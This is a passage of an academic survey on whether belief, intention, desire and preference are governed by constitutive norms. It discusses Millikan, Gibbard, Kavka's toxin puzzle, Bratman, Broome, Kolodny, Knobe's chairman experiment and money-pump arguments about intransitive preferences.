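Representations can have norms of this kind too. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, and José, a city planner, draws a plan for rebuilding parts of the city. The two drawings happen to be identical, because Joe's mistakes match the changes José wants. Joe's map is inaccurate, but José's plan is not. Since the drawings are identical, this difference must come from what they are for. The map ought to match the city, whereas the city is supposed to be changed to match the plan.

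Jarvis thinks that beliefs resemble maps and desires resemble plans. Part of what makes a state the belief that the crate contains 125 marbles is that the state is correct if and only if the crate contains 125 marbles. This norm determines both that the state is a belief and what it is about. Maps don't follow rules, so we no longer need a prior belief to explain how the norm applies. It also doesn't matter whether "ought" implies "can", because the norm doesn't require anyone to do anything.

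A map normally gets its purpose from the person who draws it, and if beliefs got theirs the same way, the regress would return. Jarvis points out that hearts have the purpose of pumping blood although nobody designed them. One explanation, which goes back to Larry Wright and which Ruth Millikan applied to the mind, is roughly that a thing's purpose is whatever it can do that explains why it exists. This would give the squirrel's fear a norm even though no one corrects squirrels. But the explanation has counterexamples. A low stock market can frighten investors, and their fear can keep the market low, but staying low is not the market's purpose. Jarvis does not think his own theory has to rely on natural selection.

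The regress is gone, but the charge that the norms explain nothing is harder to answer. If hearts exist because they pumped blood for our ancestors, we can describe that history without saying that hearts ought to pump blood. Jarvis replies that norms of this kind do explain things, giving the example of a drinks machine that dispenses drinks partly because it ought to, since its builders took account of what such machines ought to do. But the builders' thoughts explain what the machine does, and hearts had no builders. Kripke's puzzle can also return. If neither I nor my ancestors ever had to add numbers as large as 57, then a history of successful adding fits quus as well as plus.

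Jarvis's norms are also weaker than the one in Kripke's premise, which was about what I ought to answer. Jarvis accepts that a machine built to torture children ought, in his sense, to torture them, and that this gives nobody a reason to use it. So a false belief may be defective in the way a broken mousetrap is, but it does not follow that the believer ought to do anything.

Ulf Hlobil (2015) and Eric Tracy (2020) keep the idea that the norms apply to thinkers but deny that thinkers always have to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways this could work. The norms could be like ice hockey's rule against spearing, which players accept even when they break it on purpose, or like the laws of a state, which apply even to citizens who do not accept them.

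The hockey model doesn't remove the difficulty. Whenever someone followed a rule in forming a belief, she would need another belief or similar state formed without such guidance. That would be surprising if belief is essentially something that rules can guide. Hlobil suggests that no separate attitude is needed, because reasoning just *is* trying to reason correctly. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a person might try to reason correctly and fail to reason at all.

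The legal model is more promising, but laws are in force because legislators passed them and courts apply them, and these people have beliefs and intentions. Hlobil, like Brandom, appeals to other people. In *Meaning Still Not Normative* (2020), Reinikainen, a critic of the proposal, describes it as replacing guidance with assessment. On this view, a norm applies to me if others can appropriately assess what I do, whether or not the norm guides me. But assessors need thoughts with content, and we have to explain where the first assessors got theirs. If we say instead that the rules would apply even if nobody could assess anyone, we again have to explain what it is for them to apply. The parallel with laws doesn't explain this, because no law is in force independently of everybody's attitudes.

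### Gibbard on the concept of meaning

Allan Gibbard's *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) avoids the dilemma by giving up the claim that norms fix content. He holds that the concept of meaning is normative but the property is not. His view covers thoughts as well as words, because in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009) he takes the meaning of a word to be the concept it voices.

Gibbard is an expressivist about normative language. As Evers explains in a review of the book, expressivists define "ought" by describing the state of mind that people express when they use the word, rather than by giving a synonym. For Gibbard this state is a kind of planning, so to say that someone ought to leave is, roughly, to plan to leave if in her situation. Claims about meaning involve the same sort of planning. In an example that Hill discusses, anyone who ought to accept "Snow is white" ought to reject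 "Nothing is white", given what the words mean. Similarly, if I mean addition by "plus", I ought to go on to 125 and not to 5. Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, takes this to follow from having the right kind of plans.

As Kripke argued, we can't deduce "She ought to answer 125" from "She is disposed to answer 125". But the gap between the two statements may only be between concepts, as with water and H2O, so it doesn't show that dispositions or other natural facts can't fix meaning.

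The drawback is that an opponent of normativism about content itself can accept all of this. Gibbard's use of "ought" to define meaning is also disputed. Alex Byrne objects that people might have a religious duty to apply the word "green" to all and only green things. They ought to use it that way in that case, but this "ought" would have nothing to do with what the word means. Gibbard needs an "ought" that excludes such cases, and he can't single it out as the one that comes from meaning, since meaning is what he is trying to define.

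Plans have content too. A plan to answer 125 differs from a plan to answer 5, and on Gibbard's view even saying which plan someone has involves planning by the speaker. He can accept this because he is explaining what people do when they ascribe content, not how plans first came to have it.

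## Norms of intention, 1983 to 2005

Gibbard explained talk of meaning in terms of plans, and plans consist of intentions. In the 1980s two American philosophers, Gregory Kavka and Michael Bratman, asked what it takes to have an intention and what is wrong with a person whose intentions don't fit together.

### A prize for intending

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you will have been paid or not before the time comes to drink it.

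Intending to drink the toxin is harder than it sounds. If at midnight you expect to pour it away once you have been paid, you do not intend to drink it. Planning to intend it now and change your mind in the morning does not work either, because someone with that plan at most intends to intend to drink it. Hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink would give you a separate reason to do so, but the contract rules this out, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, you can only keep telling yourself that you will drink it.

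You would gladly drink the toxin if you had to drink it to get the million, so fear of the illness isn't what stops you from intending to. Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. You have an excellent reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. He argued that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe, a parallel that Nishi Shah later developed. David Gauthier disagreed. He thought that if you do better by intending to drink and then drinking than by doing neither, it is rational to drink when the time comes, and someone who sees this can win the prize. But by the afternoon the money is already yours, and drinking would only make you ill for a day.

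According to Kavka, it is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to intend to drink just for the prize. A normativist may want to say that an intention *ought* to answer to reasons for the act. But if nobody could form the intention to drink just for the prize, a norm against it would conflict with the principle that "ought" implies the possibility of violation. To find norms on intention, we need cases where people have the intentions in question and are open to criticism for having them.

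### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from the fact that people have limited time and ability to think things through. So they settle some matters in advance and reason from those decisions. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday stops considering whether to go, works out how to get to the airport, and turns down invitations for Sunday evening.

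Desires don't work like this. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, points out that he can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational. If he *intended* to do both, he would be. Write I(A) for "she intends to do A" and B(p) for "she believes that p". Rationality then requires the following, other things being equal:

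Consistency: not [I(A) and I(C) and B(she cannot do both A and C)]

Combination: if it is rational to have both I(A) and I(C), it is not irrational to have I(A and C)

Means and ends: if I(E) and B(she will achieve E only if she intends M), then I(M)

The first formula covers only the simplest case. Bratman's full requirement is that a person could carry out her whole plan if her beliefs were true. Three intentions can fail this requirement even if any two of them could be carried out together.

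The third formula uses the condition "only if she intends M" rather than "only if M happens" because of cases like one of John Broome's, which Núñez (2020) quotes in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*. Someone intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to catch the plane. Her neighbour's donkey wakes her at six every morning anyway, so she does not need to intend to wake up.

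The requirement of combination rules out defining an intention to do something as being set on doing it and thinking that one will more likely than not succeed. Suppose a woman gives herself a 60 per cent chance of finishing a report and, independently, a 60 per cent chance of fixing her bicycle. Her chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, so on this definition she could rationally intend each but not both together. Bratman rejects the definition because the point of having intentions is to combine them into larger plans.

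### The game with two targets

Bratman tests these requirements with a video game in which the player guides a missile to a target. The player is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts that he will hit the target. He can play with either hand, so he plays two such games at once, each offering a reward. He knows that the games are linked and will both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He tries for both anyway and hits target 1, just as he was trying to.

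Playing both games can be sensible. Suppose that each shot has probability *p* of being on target, independently of the other, and that he wins nothing if both are. His chance of winning is *p* if he plays one game and 2*p*(1 − *p*) if he plays both, which is greater than *p* whenever *p* is less than one half. If *p* is 0.3, playing both raises his chance from 30 to 42 per cent.

Bratman uses the case to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally. The player hit target 1 intentionally, since he wanted to hit it, aimed at it and used his skill. On the Simple View, he therefore intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, so his intentions would be inconsistent and he would be irrational. He has done nothing irrational, so the Simple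 View is false. Bratman suggests that the player instead intended to *try* to hit each target.

Hugh McCann thought that this saved the requirement at too high a price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he objected that Bratman needs several states that closely resemble intentions, including a "guiding desire" to hit each target. One alternative is to say that the player does intend to hit both and that the demand for consistency can be outweighed. Núñez offers people who find this attractive a weaker requirement:

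If I(A) and B(if she intended C, then because of that she would not do A), then not I(C).

The player can satisfy this weaker requirement. He doubts his aim, so he doesn't think that merely intending to hit target 2 would make him miss target 1. If the targets were so easy that he was sure to hit whatever he intended to, each intention would defeat the other, and having both would be irrational even on the weaker requirement. The arithmetic supports this, because with *p* at 0.9, playing both games lowers his chance of a reward from 90 to 18 per cent. Núñez knows of no convincing counterexample to the weaker requirement, so the game shows at most that Bratman's formula is too strong.

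### Norms or descriptions

An anti-normativist could read Bratman's requirements as describing how intentions work. On this reading, intentions normally lead people to look for means and rule out conflicting options, just as hearts normally pump blood.

But the requirements can't be exceptionless laws. Bratman imagines that he intends to stop at a bookstore while cycling home, but knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike. He may have no belief that he will stop. He might even intend to stop while believing that he won't, which would be irrational, but he would still have the intention. The requirements apply even to someone who breaks them, as the rules for moving chess pieces do.

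This leaves open what "irrational" means beyond "unusual". In 1987 Bratman gave a pragmatic answer. Planners who keep their intentions consistent and follow through on the means get more of what they rationally want in the long run. Papineau, who traces norms of judgement to what people value, could accept a similar account of intention, since it justifies the requirements on intention by their results.

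A more ambitious answer would be that the norms are part of the intention itself. In *The Subjective Authority of Intention*, O'Brien compares two women who double-book Thursday evening, leave the Christmas cake too late and never get past the first chapter of *War and Peace*. One reproaches herself and tries to put things right, while the other feels no inclination to do either. O'Brien holds that adopting an intention partly involves coming to see oneself as open to criticism if one fails to carry it out. If so, the second woman's complete indifference is evidence that she never had the intentions.

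But O'Brien is explaining why intentions *feel* binding, and she treats whether they are binding as a separate question. Seeing oneself as open to criticism is a psychological state, and an anti-normativist can describe it without agreeing that the criticism is justified.

### Reasons from nowhere

A simple explanation of why it is wrong to drop an intention for no reason is that intending to do something gives one a reason to do it. Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, calls this the naive explanation and notes that most philosophers reject it. If a man intends to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance, his intention does not give him a reason to do it. Bratman called the illicit creation of reasons from intentions "bootstrapping".

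Broome gave a milder example in 2001. Someone has no reason for or against doing something, and she decides to do it. If her intention is a reason to do it, it is the only reason either way, so she now ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this effect.

The naive explanation also makes intentions too weak. Stronger reasons can outweigh a reason, but the requirement to intend the means is strict. If a woman intends to be in Paris tonight and believes that she must book a ticket, she does not satisfy the requirement by counting her intention as one reason to book and then not booking.

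Verbeek nevertheless thinks that people often create reasons by forming intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a cautious version, on which an intention can add a reason only if the action would have been rational without it. This version excludes the poisoner and fits decisions between equally good options, as when someone picks one of two good restaurants and then has some reason to stop wondering about the other. But it can't explain the strict requirements, which apply to foolish plans as well as sensible ones.

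Broome (1999), in *Normative requirements*, separated these requirements from reasons. His solution uses the wide reading of "ought" from the example of the Thursday train. With R for "rationality requires that", it comes to this:

R(if I(E) and B(she will achieve E only if she intends M), then I(M))

The requirement is rightly strict, but the poisoner can comply by giving up his plan to kill his uncle, so the plan alone gives him no reason to buy poison. Bratman later adopted the same formulation.

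The drawback is that the formula doesn't distinguish between ways of complying with it. A man who intends to get fit and believes that he must give up smoking to do so can comply by persuading himself that smoking doesn't matter. He is then coherent, but he has ignored his evidence. Broome can say that the man violates some other requirement. But even if the formula is right about what rationality requires, it gives no reason to do what rationality requires.

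### Whether there is a reason to be rational

In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way describes the issue as whether rationality is normative in the way morality and prudence are, or only in the way freemasonry and etiquette are. Freemasonry has requirements, but most people have no reason to follow them. Niko Kolodny argued in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that we have no reason to be rational as such.

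Kolodny first questions the wide reading. Suppose a woman believes she has conclusive reason to see a doctor but does not intend to go. She can rationally resolve the conflict by forming the intention, but not by reasoning, "I don't intend to go, so I must not have conclusive reason to." Kolodny concludes that at least some rational requirements concern how people move from one attitude to another, and that these are narrow. In this case, if she believes she has conclusive reason to go, rationality requires her to intend to go.

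Suppose there is always a reason to do what rationality requires. Then anyone who believes, however foolishly, that she has conclusive reason to do something has a reason to intend to do it. This is bootstrapping again, starting from a belief about reasons instead of an intention. Kolodny thinks we should give up the supposition. He also doesn't think coherence is worth having for its own sake, and he later compared it to "psychic tidiness".

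He still has to explain why irrationality seems to be a genuine failing. On his account, the requirement's apparent force comes from the reasons the person believes she has. The woman who thinks she has conclusive reason to see a doctor feels that she must go, and has no separate sense that she ought to be coherent. A friend who tells her it would be irrational not to go is pointing out what follows from the woman's view, and need not share it.

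This works well for her, but less well for means and ends. O'Brien describes a woman who decides to go to the pub at lunchtime while judging that she shouldn't. On the way she remembers she needs cash, and thinks she *must* stop at the cash machine. O'Brien uses the example against attempts to explain the hold of intentions by the reasons people think they have. It is just as much a problem for Kolodny, because the woman doesn't believe there is good enough reason to go to the pub. He could reply that no real requirement applies to her and that the feeling is misleading. In 2008 he did reject the requirement of consistency between intentions as a myth, as Joseph Raz had rejected requirements on means and ends in 2005. Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that Kolodny's explanation of the appearance fails.

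In 1999 Broome had called the requirements of rationality normative, but in *Is rationality normative?* (2007) he found no satisfactory argument that they give anyone a reason to comply. Being rational may help people achieve what they ought to achieve, but he did not think this was enough to establish such a reason.

### Later defences

Bratman came to agree that pragmatic benefits are not enough to justify norms of coherence. A general habit of sticking to one's plans may be useful, but that doesn't show that there is any reason to be coherent in a case where coherence does no good. If the usefulness of the habit gives a reason in every case, the bootstrapping problem returns. If it doesn't, planners have good reason to keep a habit that sometimes makes them act without good reason.

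Bratman's later reply, in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), appeals to the value of governing one's own life. If someone intends to spend Thursday in Leeds and also intends to spend it in Paris, there is no clear fact about where she stands on how to spend the day. A person governs her life only if her actions come from where she stands, so incoherent plans prevent her from governing it. She normally has a reason to govern her life, and therefore a reason to be coherent in the particular case. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) extends this argument to self-governance over time, which supports a modest tendency to keep to earlier plans.

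Kieran Setiya raised the familiar difficulty about people who cannot give up an intention. If the poisoner is one of them, a reason to be coherent looks like a reason to intend to buy the poison. Bratman can reply that someone who can't revise an intention isn't governing himself in that matter, whatever else he intends. This answers the objection, but it shows how much the argument depends on the value of self-governance. Someone who didn't value self-governance could still have intentions, so Bratman has given planners a reason to obey the norms without showing that the reason is part of what an intention is.

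Other defenders have tried to do without an outside reason. Southwood, in *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality*, compares the demand for one with the question "Why be moral?" H. A. Prichard thought it a mistake to seek a non-moral justification of morality, and Southwood thinks the same of seeking an independent justification of rationality. He proposes instead to explain what rational requirements are in a way that shows why they are normative by nature. This is much closer to normativism, and a later view, normative essentialism, builds such requirements into the attitudes. But freemasons could also refuse to justify their rules, so Southwood's defence needs an explanation that works for rationality and not for freemasonry.

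Benjamin Kiesewetter takes another approach in his 2017 book *The Normativity of Rationality*. A review of the book observes that if being rational is just responding correctly to reasons, it is trivial that we have reason to be rational. It is harder to explain why incoherence always seems wrong. On this view, someone who intends an end but not the means must have misjudged the reasons for one or the other.

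In *Recent Writings on Normativity and Rationality* (2023), Broome summarizes what he calls his "quick objection" to views of this kind. The objection is that rationality depends only on a person's mind, whereas what she has reason to do also depends on the world. For example, two people with exactly the same thoughts might each be about to drink what she takes to be water, when one of the glasses contains Kavka's toxin. They are equally rational, but only one of them has a strong reason not to drink. Kiesewetter replies that reasons, properly understood, also depend only on the mind, while Errol Lord replies that rationality does not depend only on the mind. Kiesewetter's reply seems better suited to this case, because nothing available to the person with the toxin counts against drinking. But his reply implies that the toxin in her glass is not by itself a reason not to drink.

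### The chairman who did not care

Experiments on ordinary judgements brought a different kind of norm into the discussion. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story that came in two versions. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers. In the other version, the program helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

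Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said that he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of danger, only 30 per cent said that he did so intentionally. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project repeated the chairman study with nearly 8,000 people and found a larger difference than Knobe had.

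The explanation is more disputed. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily apply the concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. Edouard Machery proposed that people see the harm as something the chairman accepts in return for profit. In his own experiment, a man buying a smoothie learns that the price has gone up by a dollar and says he doesn't care. Most people said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though paying it isn't immoral. Far fewer said he intentionally got a free commemorative cup that came with the drink.

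Richard Holton's explanation appeals to norms in general. A person violates a norm intentionally if they know they are violating it, but complies with it intentionally only if the norm guides them. This fits another of Knobe's experiments, in which a company in Nazi Germany either breaks or obeys a racial identification law as a side effect of seeking profit. People were more inclined to call the violation intentional than the compliance, although breaking that law was the better thing to do.

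Even on Knobe's own explanation, the result concerns when people say that someone *did* something intentionally. In 1984, Bratman had already distinguished doing something intentionally from intending to do it. He argued that concern with responsibility may affect which actions we call intentional without affecting which intentions we ascribe. The chairman's case shows why we should distinguish the two. He planned only to make money. If the program turned out to be clean, he would not look for another way to harm the environment, whereas we would expect someone who intended the harm to do so.

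The norms also differ. The chairman violates a norm about how to treat the environment, though his plans are coherent. A constitutive norm of intention would apply to anyone who intends anything, even someone whose plans affect nobody else, and whether or not observers had any moral views. So an anti-normativist can accept Knobe's finding as a fact about how people use the word "intentionally", and the case for normativism about intention would be no weaker if the finding turned out to be an effect of conversation.

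## Norms of desire and preference, from 1991

Bratman's example of basketball and the unfinished paper suggests that desires don't have to fit together as intentions do. People also often feel no need to justify their desires, and someone who wants vanilla ice cream may have no justification to give. This makes desire the hardest case for normativism. If any norm governs desire, the obvious candidate is that what we want should be good.

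### Seeing something as good

The traditional basis for such a norm is the view that to want something is to see it as good. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, quotes Aristotle's statement that the object of desire is "either good or the apparent good". Medieval philosophers turned this into the slogan that we desire things only "under the guise of the good". Archer mentions two attractions of the view. First, if you ask me why I am going to the kitchen, "I want a glass of water" is normally a satisfactory answer, which suggests that desires provide reasons. Second, if desires didn't provide reasons, people would do many everyday things for no reason.

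Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, distinguishes three versions of the view. On the first, wanting to go to the opera is believing that going would be good. On the second, wanting is more like perception, and going appears good to me as a star appears bright. On the third, the goodness belongs to the attitude itself, just as believing something is a way of representing it as true. The first version is the least plausible, because young children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting.

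None of these versions yet gives us a norm, because whether someone sees going to the opera as good is a psychological fact. A normativist has to add that her desire to go is mistaken if going would not be good, just as a belief is mistaken if it is false.

### Wanting what one takes to be bad

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) argues that desire does not aim at the good in the way that belief aims at the truth. Someone who believes that it is raining regards it as true that it is raining, but so, in a way, does someone who assumes it for the sake of argument or daydreams about it. Belief differs because people keep it only until the evidence counts against it, whereas they keep an assumption while it helps the argument and a daydream while they enjoy it.

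Desire's relatives, such as wishing and hoping, also treat something as to be brought about. If desire aimed at the good, that aim should distinguish it from them. Velleman thinks its aim at the *attainable* distinguishes it. I can wish for the impossible and hope for something that seems to have happened already, but I can only want what seems possible and has not yet come about.

This argument isn't decisive, because desire could aim at what is both attainable and good. Velleman's examples of perverse desires are more of a problem for the traditional view. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is obviously false, but people do want things they themselves describe as bad. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan cries, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe suggested that he might see evil as good because it keeps his will free. Velleman objects that this reading turns him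 into "a rather sappy Satan", who is still pursuing something good.

Velleman also describes a man in despair who smashes crockery because doing so is worthless. He isn't trying to feel better, which he regards as one more absurd project. If smashing things seemed a good thing to do, even for someone in his condition, he would avoid it. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, gives the more ordinary example of someone who makes a cutting remark precisely because it will hurt.

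A defender of the traditional view can reply that appearances may survive a contrary judgement. Two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Similarly, smashing the plates might appear good to the man although he judges it worthless. But he would deny that it even appears good. If our only evidence against him is that he wants to do it, then "it appears good to him" adds nothing to "he wants it".

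### The man who turns on radios

In a 1993 paper, the American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add that this is not a reflex. He will go into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives.

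Quinn was sure that the man's disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio, even if he would lose nothing by doing so, but was undecided about whether to call it a desire. If it is one, a person can have a desire that gives them no reason to act.

Smithies and Weiss deny that the man's disposition to turn on radios is a desire. As they understand the ordinary concept, desires have to provide reasons for action as well as cause it. They think the man lacks any feeling of attraction to turning on radios. Believing that it is valuable would not give him a reason to do it, because the belief would be irrational. A hungry animal, by contrast, has a reason to look for food without having any beliefs about value. Smithies and Weiss conclude that our basic desires, which don't depend on beliefs or other desires, are feelings of attraction or aversion, or dispositions to have them. Wanting to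 take cod liver oil is not basic, because it depends on wanting to avoid joint pain and believing that the oil will help.

This makes desire normative in one respect, since desires by nature give people reasons. But it doesn't follow that desires are subject to norms, and Smithies and Weiss deny that basic desires are. They compare basic desires to perceptions, which can conflict without being irrational, and say that conflicts between desires are for practical reasoning to resolve.

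Archer doubts that desires give reasons even in this way. Perceiving rain gives me a reason to believe that it is raining because it makes me aware of a fact that doesn't depend on my perceiving it. Archer argues that a desire merely selects one action over another, and that we have good reason to think it is no more rational a guide than tossing a coin. He accepts that the *fact* that someone has a desire can be a reason. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands for the sixth time may have a reason to do so, to get rid of the urge. But any fact can be a reason in this sense. For example, the fact that I am bleeding heavily is a reason to go to hospital.

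### Desire and what ought to be

Lauria proposes that to desire something is to represent it as what *ought to be*, which is different from what someone ought to do. If Sam wants it to be sunny in London, he represents sunshine as what ought to be, although nobody can bring it about. So Lauria can say that the world should fit our desires without implying that anyone or anything ought to act.

Lauria argues that his account also explains some other features of desire better than the traditional view. One is that people stop wanting something when they think they have it. It would be odd for Sam to say "I want to see Niagara Falls" while looking at them, though he might want to go on looking. People can still see something as good when they think they have it, since they are often glad of what they already have. Another feature is that seeing something as good can explain a desire. Sam may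 want to swim in the river because swimming seems good to him. If wanting to swim were the same thing as swimming seeming good to him, this explanation would be circular.

The argument about explanation is a strong one against identifying desire with an evaluation, but it does not count against every view on which people want only what they see as good. It is less clear that Lauria's account does better with the Niagara Falls example. I can think that something ought to be so while also thinking that it is so, as when I think that a guilty man is in prison and ought to be. Lauria would need to show that desire involves a different way of representing what ought to be.

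Representing something as what ought to be is also still a psychological fact. To get a norm, we need to add a standard by which desires can be mistaken. Lauria, in *Desiderative Truth*, does this by distinguishing whether a desire is satisfied from whether it is correct. A belief is correct whenever its content is true, but someone who wants to eat pictures of food may get what he wants and still have a mistaken desire. Conversely, there is nothing wrong with wanting to be in Granada while one is in Lisbon. Lauria considers two standards for a desire that *p*:

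The traditional standard: the desire is correct if and only if *p* is good.

Lauria's standard: the desire is correct if and only if *p* ought to be.

Under the traditional standard, conflicting desires can both be correct. Antigone wants to be loyal to her brother and to be a good citizen, and each is good, though she can't be both. This fits Bratman's observation about basketball and the paper. Desire differs importantly from belief in this respect, since two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

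Lauria's case against the traditional standard rests on capricious desires. For example, Sally's friends want to go to the pizzeria next door. She likes pizza and knows that the Korean restaurant is no better, but she insists on the Korean restaurant and is annoyed when they don't go. By the traditional standard her desire is correct, because going to the Korean restaurant would be good. Lauria thinks her desire is mistaken, because going there isn't something that ought to be the case in order for her to be happy.

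But the fault may lie in Sally's behaviour, not her desire. If she had wanted Korean food just as much, but had mentioned it once and then gone cheerfully to the pizzeria, it would be hard to say what she had got wrong. An anti-normativist can also accept that some desires are for good things and others are not, without accepting that desires by nature ought to be for something good.

### Desires as dispositions

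The main alternative view is that a desire is a disposition to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call this the main dogma about desire. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which Smithies and Weiss quote, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

This account easily covers animals and young children. It also covers the despairing man, since he can be disposed to smash plates whatever he thinks of doing so. It allows for desires that nobody acts on, such as wanting to change the past, because someone might try to change it if he thought he could. And it implies that Quinn's man does want to turn on radios. That sounds strange because his desire is unusually isolated, without the pleasure or disappointment that normally goes with wanting something, and because he has no reason to satisfy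 it.

Lauria's best counterexample is a depressed Romeo who has lost every disposition to act but still wants Juliet to be well. If this is possible, a desire can't just be a disposition to act. But an anti-normativist can also include dispositions to feel. Romeo may be disposed to feel relief at good news of Juliet and distress at bad news, and these feelings can exist without a norm. On this broader account, typical desires involve both action and feeling. Romeo has only the feelings and Quinn's man has only the actions, so whether we call their states desires depends partly on where we draw the boundary. The account has no standard by which a desire could be incorrect, but the examples so far give us little reason to think every desire is subject to one.

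### Preferences that go round in a circle

The case for norms looks better when we turn to preferences, which compare things. Write A ≻ B for "she prefers A to B", and A ∼ B for "she is indifferent between A and B". Decision theorists commonly require:

Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ∼ B

Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C

Completeness is not very plausible as a norm. Someone choosing between becoming a nurse and a carpenter may have no preference. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year for nursing would settle the matter, but it may not. In that case she hasn't ranked the two careers, and that isn't obviously a failing.

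Transitivity is a more serious candidate. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home:

H ≻ R, R ≻ M, M ≻ H.

Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip, and each of these preferences is strong enough that he would pay £10 to get the option he prefers. A trader offers him Rome in exchange for the ticket and £10, and he accepts. He then pays £10 to swap Rome for staying at home, and another £10 to swap staying at home for the mountaineering trip. He now has the ticket he started with and £30 less. After ten rounds he will have lost £300. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump.

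The argument leaves open which holiday Maurice should prefer. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which tells a similar story about pizza toppings, points out that any consistent ordering would prevent someone from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with. Three toppings can be ranked without ties in six ways, and any of the six would prevent this.

But Maurice can also protect himself by looking ahead. If he knows that there will be exactly these three offers, he can see that if he gives up Rome for home, he will end up mountaineering and £30 poorer. He would rather go to Rome and be £10 poorer, so he refuses the second swap. More elaborate pumps may still work on him. In any case, the pump is bad because Maurice loses money he wants to keep, and an anti-normativist can accept that this gives Maurice a reason to avoid it. It doesn't follow that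 transitivity is part of what preferences are.

### Describing Maurice's options

Maurice has a better defence. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, tells the story, Maurice thinks that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. Let H*r* be staying at home after turning down Rome, and H*m* staying at home after turning down mountaineering. His preferences are then

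H*r* ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H*m*,

and there is no circle.

But anyone can use this defence. Suppose we describe every option by what the person turned down to get it. Maurice's three choices then involve six options: home instead of Rome, Rome instead of home, Rome instead of mountaineering, mountaineering instead of Rome, mountaineering instead of home, and home instead of mountaineering. Each option appears in only one choice, so transitivity, which applies only to choices that share an option, never applies. The same is true of any set of choices between pairs described this way. Broome concluded that transitivity rules out nothing unless rationality limits the distinctions people may draw.

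Broome suggested two ways of limiting them. One is to treat two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is not a rational ground for preference, then H*r* and H*m* are the same option, and Maurice's preferences are circular again. The other is to let Maurice distinguish them but require him to be indifferent, so that H*r* ∼ H*m*. Maurice violates this requirement, because his preferences imply that H*r* ≻ H*m*. Broome did not decide whether Maurice is irrational.

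Broome's limits on rational preference are a problem for followers of David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans think that any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the person's other preferences. They can't accept Broome's limits, which rule out some preferences because of their content. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) therefore argued that Humeans must allow any pattern of what he calls practical preferences or give up their view.

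Even if Broome is right, he has not shown that preferences are normative by nature. The norm guides the theorist's description of Maurice's options on his proposal about sameness, and applies to Maurice himself on his proposal about indifference. But in both cases Broome needs the norm to make transitivity a substantial requirement *of rationality*. If there were no such requirement, Maurice could still prefer home to Rome. Davidson could reply that someone whose preferences were circular throughout would have no preferences, just as rods that violated the rule for "longer than" would have no lengths. But this again would be a pattern that preferences must mostly fit, not yet a norm for the person who has them.

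### Humean replies

James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that Maurice's preferences are rational if he really cares about how his choice relates to the alternative he turns down. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference between H*r* and H*m*, his preferences would be irrational. As a test, Dreier suggests that Maurice imagine a choice between H*r* and mountaineering and see whether he prefers H*r*. He could never actually face this choice, because staying at home would then mean turning down mountaineering.

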